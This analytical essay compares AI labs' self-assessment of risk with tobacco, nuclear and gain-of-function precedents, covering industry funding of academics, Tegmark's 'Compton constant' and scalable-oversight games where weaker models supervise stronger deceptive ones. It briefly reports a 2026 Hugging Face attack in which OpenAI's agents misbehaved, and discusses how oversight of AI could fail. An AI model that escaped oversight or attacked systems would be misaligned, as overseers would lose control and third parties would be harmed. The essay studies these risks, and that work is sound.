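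Private and public views differed more on openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He worried that someone unscrupulous could use published research to build an unsafe system. OpenAI released this email in 2024 to defend its conduct, so it may not be typical of the company's internal papers. Even so, the email suggests at least one founder privately saw a danger in the policy the company was advertising.

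These emails are about AI in general and were written years before the models that labs now assess. The reports on the 2026 incidents are more relevant, but the companies wrote most of them afterwards. For the Hugging Face attack, the most useful evidence would be messages from May and June 2026, when OpenAI's agents had begun to misbehave and nobody yet knew how it would end. They could show whether staff recognised the danger and continued anyway, or saw the warning signs and thought them harmless.

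## Arguments for and against using these precedents for AI labs

Writers have used all four cases to argue about AI labs. The gain-of-function comparison is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone at a lab is dishonest or wrong. The tobacco comparison fits catastrophic risk poorly, because the heads of several labs discuss that risk openly, but it may fit the everyday harms of AI products better.

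### Tobacco, oil and control of the evidence

Critics who compare technology companies with tobacco and oil companies usually say that the companies know more about the harm than they admit, and that they influence what outside scientists study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for evidence of that influence by searching for financial ties between 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

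| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These figures leave out the roughly 44% of professors whose funding the researchers couldn't determine. Professors who had published on AI ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so there is no sign that the companies singled them out for grants. Nearly all of them had some tie, but even an internship many years earlier counted.

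Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the tech companies meant to bias anyone. They point out that we know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits opened their files. They say they chose tobacco partly because readers' gut reaction to it would make them take conflicts of interest more seriously. That may work, but the reaction isn't evidence that the two industries are alike.

Companies now do much of the research on AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each and academic papers 22, and companies were even more dominant in safety research. Outside experts on AI safety therefore rely heavily on insiders' work, so their agreement with insiders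 is less informative.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) adds that technology companies control the data outsiders would need to study the effects of their products. It compares this to a world in which only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate. Most of its evidence is about social media. For example, Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. The paper also wrongly claims that Exxon chose not to disclose its climate findings, when Exxon's scientists had in fact published them.

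*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that threatened industries have repeatedly tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence first. It prints a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation beside old statements on tobacco and climate, and invites readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who was honestly unsure would also ask for more evidence. The paper acknowledges that people who want "evidence-based" AI policy are a diverse group, including academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. But its main proposal, that the first regulations should make companies produce evidence, is sensible whether or not AI companies resemble tobacco companies.

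Nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the tobacco memos. According to Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic*, Amodei has said that the industry deceived people for too long by hiding the technology's risks, but he doesn't name a company or a document in the reported remarks. Lawsuits may provide better evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI and that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled.

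### Nuclear weapons and the Compton constant

People who cite the nuclear case usually accept that the scientists were able and sincere, but worry that such people can still miss something decisive. Toby Ord used both the ignition calculation and Castle Bravo to make this argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His explanation of Bravo's yield is now doubtful, but the fallout forecast supports the same argument.

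While directing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jason Matheny cited the Trinity test to argue for assessing the risks of new technologies beforehand. He said physicists showed only after the test that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, overlooking Bethe's calculation in 1942.

In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of an AI far more intelligent than they are. He told the Guardian that it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules.

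Tegmark and three students proposed the term in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, such as a debate in which the weaker model judged which side was right. They calculated how well supervision would work through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. They assumed the strongest model was enough better than the weakest that people would prefer its answers about ten times in eleven. Supervision would then succeed 9.4% of the time in a war game and 51.7% in the debate, where guessing would succeed half the time.

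These results suggest that supervision gets difficult as the gap grows, but they are a poor basis for estimating a real Compton constant. The games were simple, and the models deceived because the researchers told them to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such supervision methods in production, so the calculation may not describe what labs do.

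The paper also shows how a small risk grows with repetition. If each attempt to keep control fails with probability p, and attempts happen at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50% is

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p).

With one attempt a year, a 10% risk per attempt gives a half-life of about 6.6 years, and a 1% risk gives about 69 years. These figures assume constant risk and independent attempts, although a lab would presumably learn from near misses.

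The historical basis for the name is weak, since the physicists' report never gave a probability. Tegmark's paper calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's article. More importantly, the physicists had a theory of how nuclei fuse, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI would escape control. This is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to such estimates.

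A company that calculated its own Compton constant could multiply together probabilities based on convenient assumptions, as Fouchier did. But if it published its steps, as he did, outsiders would have more to check than a rating of "very low", even if nobody believed the final number.

### Virology and who should assess the risk

Critics of gain-of-function research object to scientists judging the safety of their own experiments. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Biomedical Research* calls for oversight by an independent national agency that neither performs nor funds research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It notes that under American rules, scientists have had to judge whether they can reasonably anticipate that their own work will produce a more infectious pathogen, and concludes that relying on self-regulation throughout is probably inappropriate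 for AI trained on dangerous pathogen data. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* says AI has already had its own "lab leaks" and calls for federal guardrails, though not a ban.

Another argument is that the public should have a say in research that endangers it, even if the insiders' risk estimates are correct. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* says that experts kept the dispute among themselves for years. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *A sober assessment of the deadly gain-of-function virus debate*, the essay accepts that ordinary citizens lack expertise but says that science that endangers the public needs the public's permission.

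The usual reply is that outsiders know too little to judge the risks. This has some merit, since Lipsitch and Inglesby never produced an estimate for Fouchier's own laboratory. But it is a reason to give independent assessors access rather than to let insiders assess themselves.

The American remedy would be harder to apply to AI labs, because the government has controlled this research mainly through grants, and frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends rules for all scientists, whether or not they have government funding.

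### The view that AI insiders exaggerate

Some critics think AI insiders overstate the danger. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that the company was using fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Fortune reported that he repeated the charge in August 2026. The Decoder reported that LeCun has also accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models, which anyone can download.

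If the labs are exaggerating the risks, they are doing the reverse of what the tobacco companies did, and their private papers should describe less danger than their public warnings. The few that have become public, such as Altman's 2015 email, don't show this. David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca that fears of extinction predate OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. Amodei has replied that Anthropic supports policies that would slow frontier companies and help smaller rivals, according to Fortune. Neither reply rules out exaggeration, because a company can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

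The computer scientist Cal Newport instead blames the labs' ideological commitment to superintelligence. This explanation is harder to dismiss, because people who already believed that AI would become extremely powerful had more reason to join a frontier lab. But this selection effect doesn't show whether the belief is true, only why many insiders share it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that insiders also work with unreleased models, so they may know something their critics don't.

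### How different AI labs really are

People who reject these comparisons point to several differences, most obviously that AI insiders often warn of greater risks than outsiders do. The biologists who asked for a pause in recombinant DNA work in 1974 also warned about their own field. Fouchier is a less reassuring precedent, because he first stressed the danger of his virus and later the safety of his laboratory. A lab that warns about future AI can likewise be too confident in the safety of the model it is selling now.

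Some AI labs began out of concern about safety. The Manhattan Project also began out of concern, that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and it continued after that fear proved unfounded. Founders' motives are therefore weak evidence of what an organisation will do once it has staff, money and a nearly finished product.

A more serious difference is that AI risk has no agreed measure or known outcome. The blogger onepercentrule, in *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, calls the tobacco analogy "tempting and treacherous" because cigarette companies spread doubt after enough was known about smoking, whereas people are arguing about AI while it is still changing. That is a good reason not to treat every AI sceptic as a tobacco lobbyist. But gain-of-function research has no agreed measure or known outcome either, and the physicists had no outcome before the Trinity test. A record without accidents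 also doesn't show much about safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

Lab employees often own shares in their companies, and none of the four cases closely matches this. Weapons physicists had salaries and virologists mostly had grants. In the valuation experiments, however, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their clients, so scientists don't need shares to become biased. Shares could bias people in either direction. An employee might play down danger to avoid regulation, or overestimate how powerful AI will become, which would make the shares seem more valuable and the danger seem greater.

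Competition between labs has more precedent. The American bomb project raced first against Germany and then against the Soviet Union. But one government controlled it and could have stopped it. AI leaders say no lab can safely stop alone, which gives even a worried insider a reason to continue.

AI labs also resemble the bomb project in that outsiders lack full access to the work. Bridgman couldn't check a classified calculation, whereas anyone in 1953 could buy cigarettes and test the tar on mice. Outside AI researchers are in between, because they can use released models but depend on the labs to see unreleased ones. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that asking a company for permission to study its systems gives academics a conflict of interest.

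None of the four cases offers a real precedent for using AI to assess AI. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude to review transcripts of its models' behaviour. If the reviewer shares a flaw with the model it reviews, it may miss the behaviour that matters. Human checking may not solve this, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no literature on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that AI can produce. Insiders' assessments of AI could therefore be less reliable than the precedents suggest, even if the insiders are more candid than the scientists in those cases.

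### How the cases were chosen

All four cases are famous because something went wrong or because people disagreed. Other writers choose their examples similarly. Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!* that companies have lied many times to sell products and that AI companies are probably doing so knowingly. She recommends the European Environment Agency's collection *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose case studies illustrate the harm caused by neglecting precaution. We can learn from such a collection how people ignore warnings, but not how often they do.

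Suppose insiders understate the danger in 20 industries out of 100. Ten of those 20 become famous through scandal, and two of the other 80 become famous for other reasons. A historian who studied the 12 famous industries would find understatement in 83% of them, although the true share across all 100 is 20%.

The toxicology surveys and the experiments on assigned roles avoid this problem, because nobody chose their participants after a disaster. The nuclear programme is less affected than tobacco, since its records include accurate predictions as well as inaccurate ones. To learn how often insiders get a risk wrong, researchers would have to choose cases before knowing the outcome. They could, for example, take every product that a regulator reviewed in one year and compare the company scientists' predictions with what happened. They would still miss technologies that insiders abandoned out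 of needless fear, because those rarely reach a regulator.
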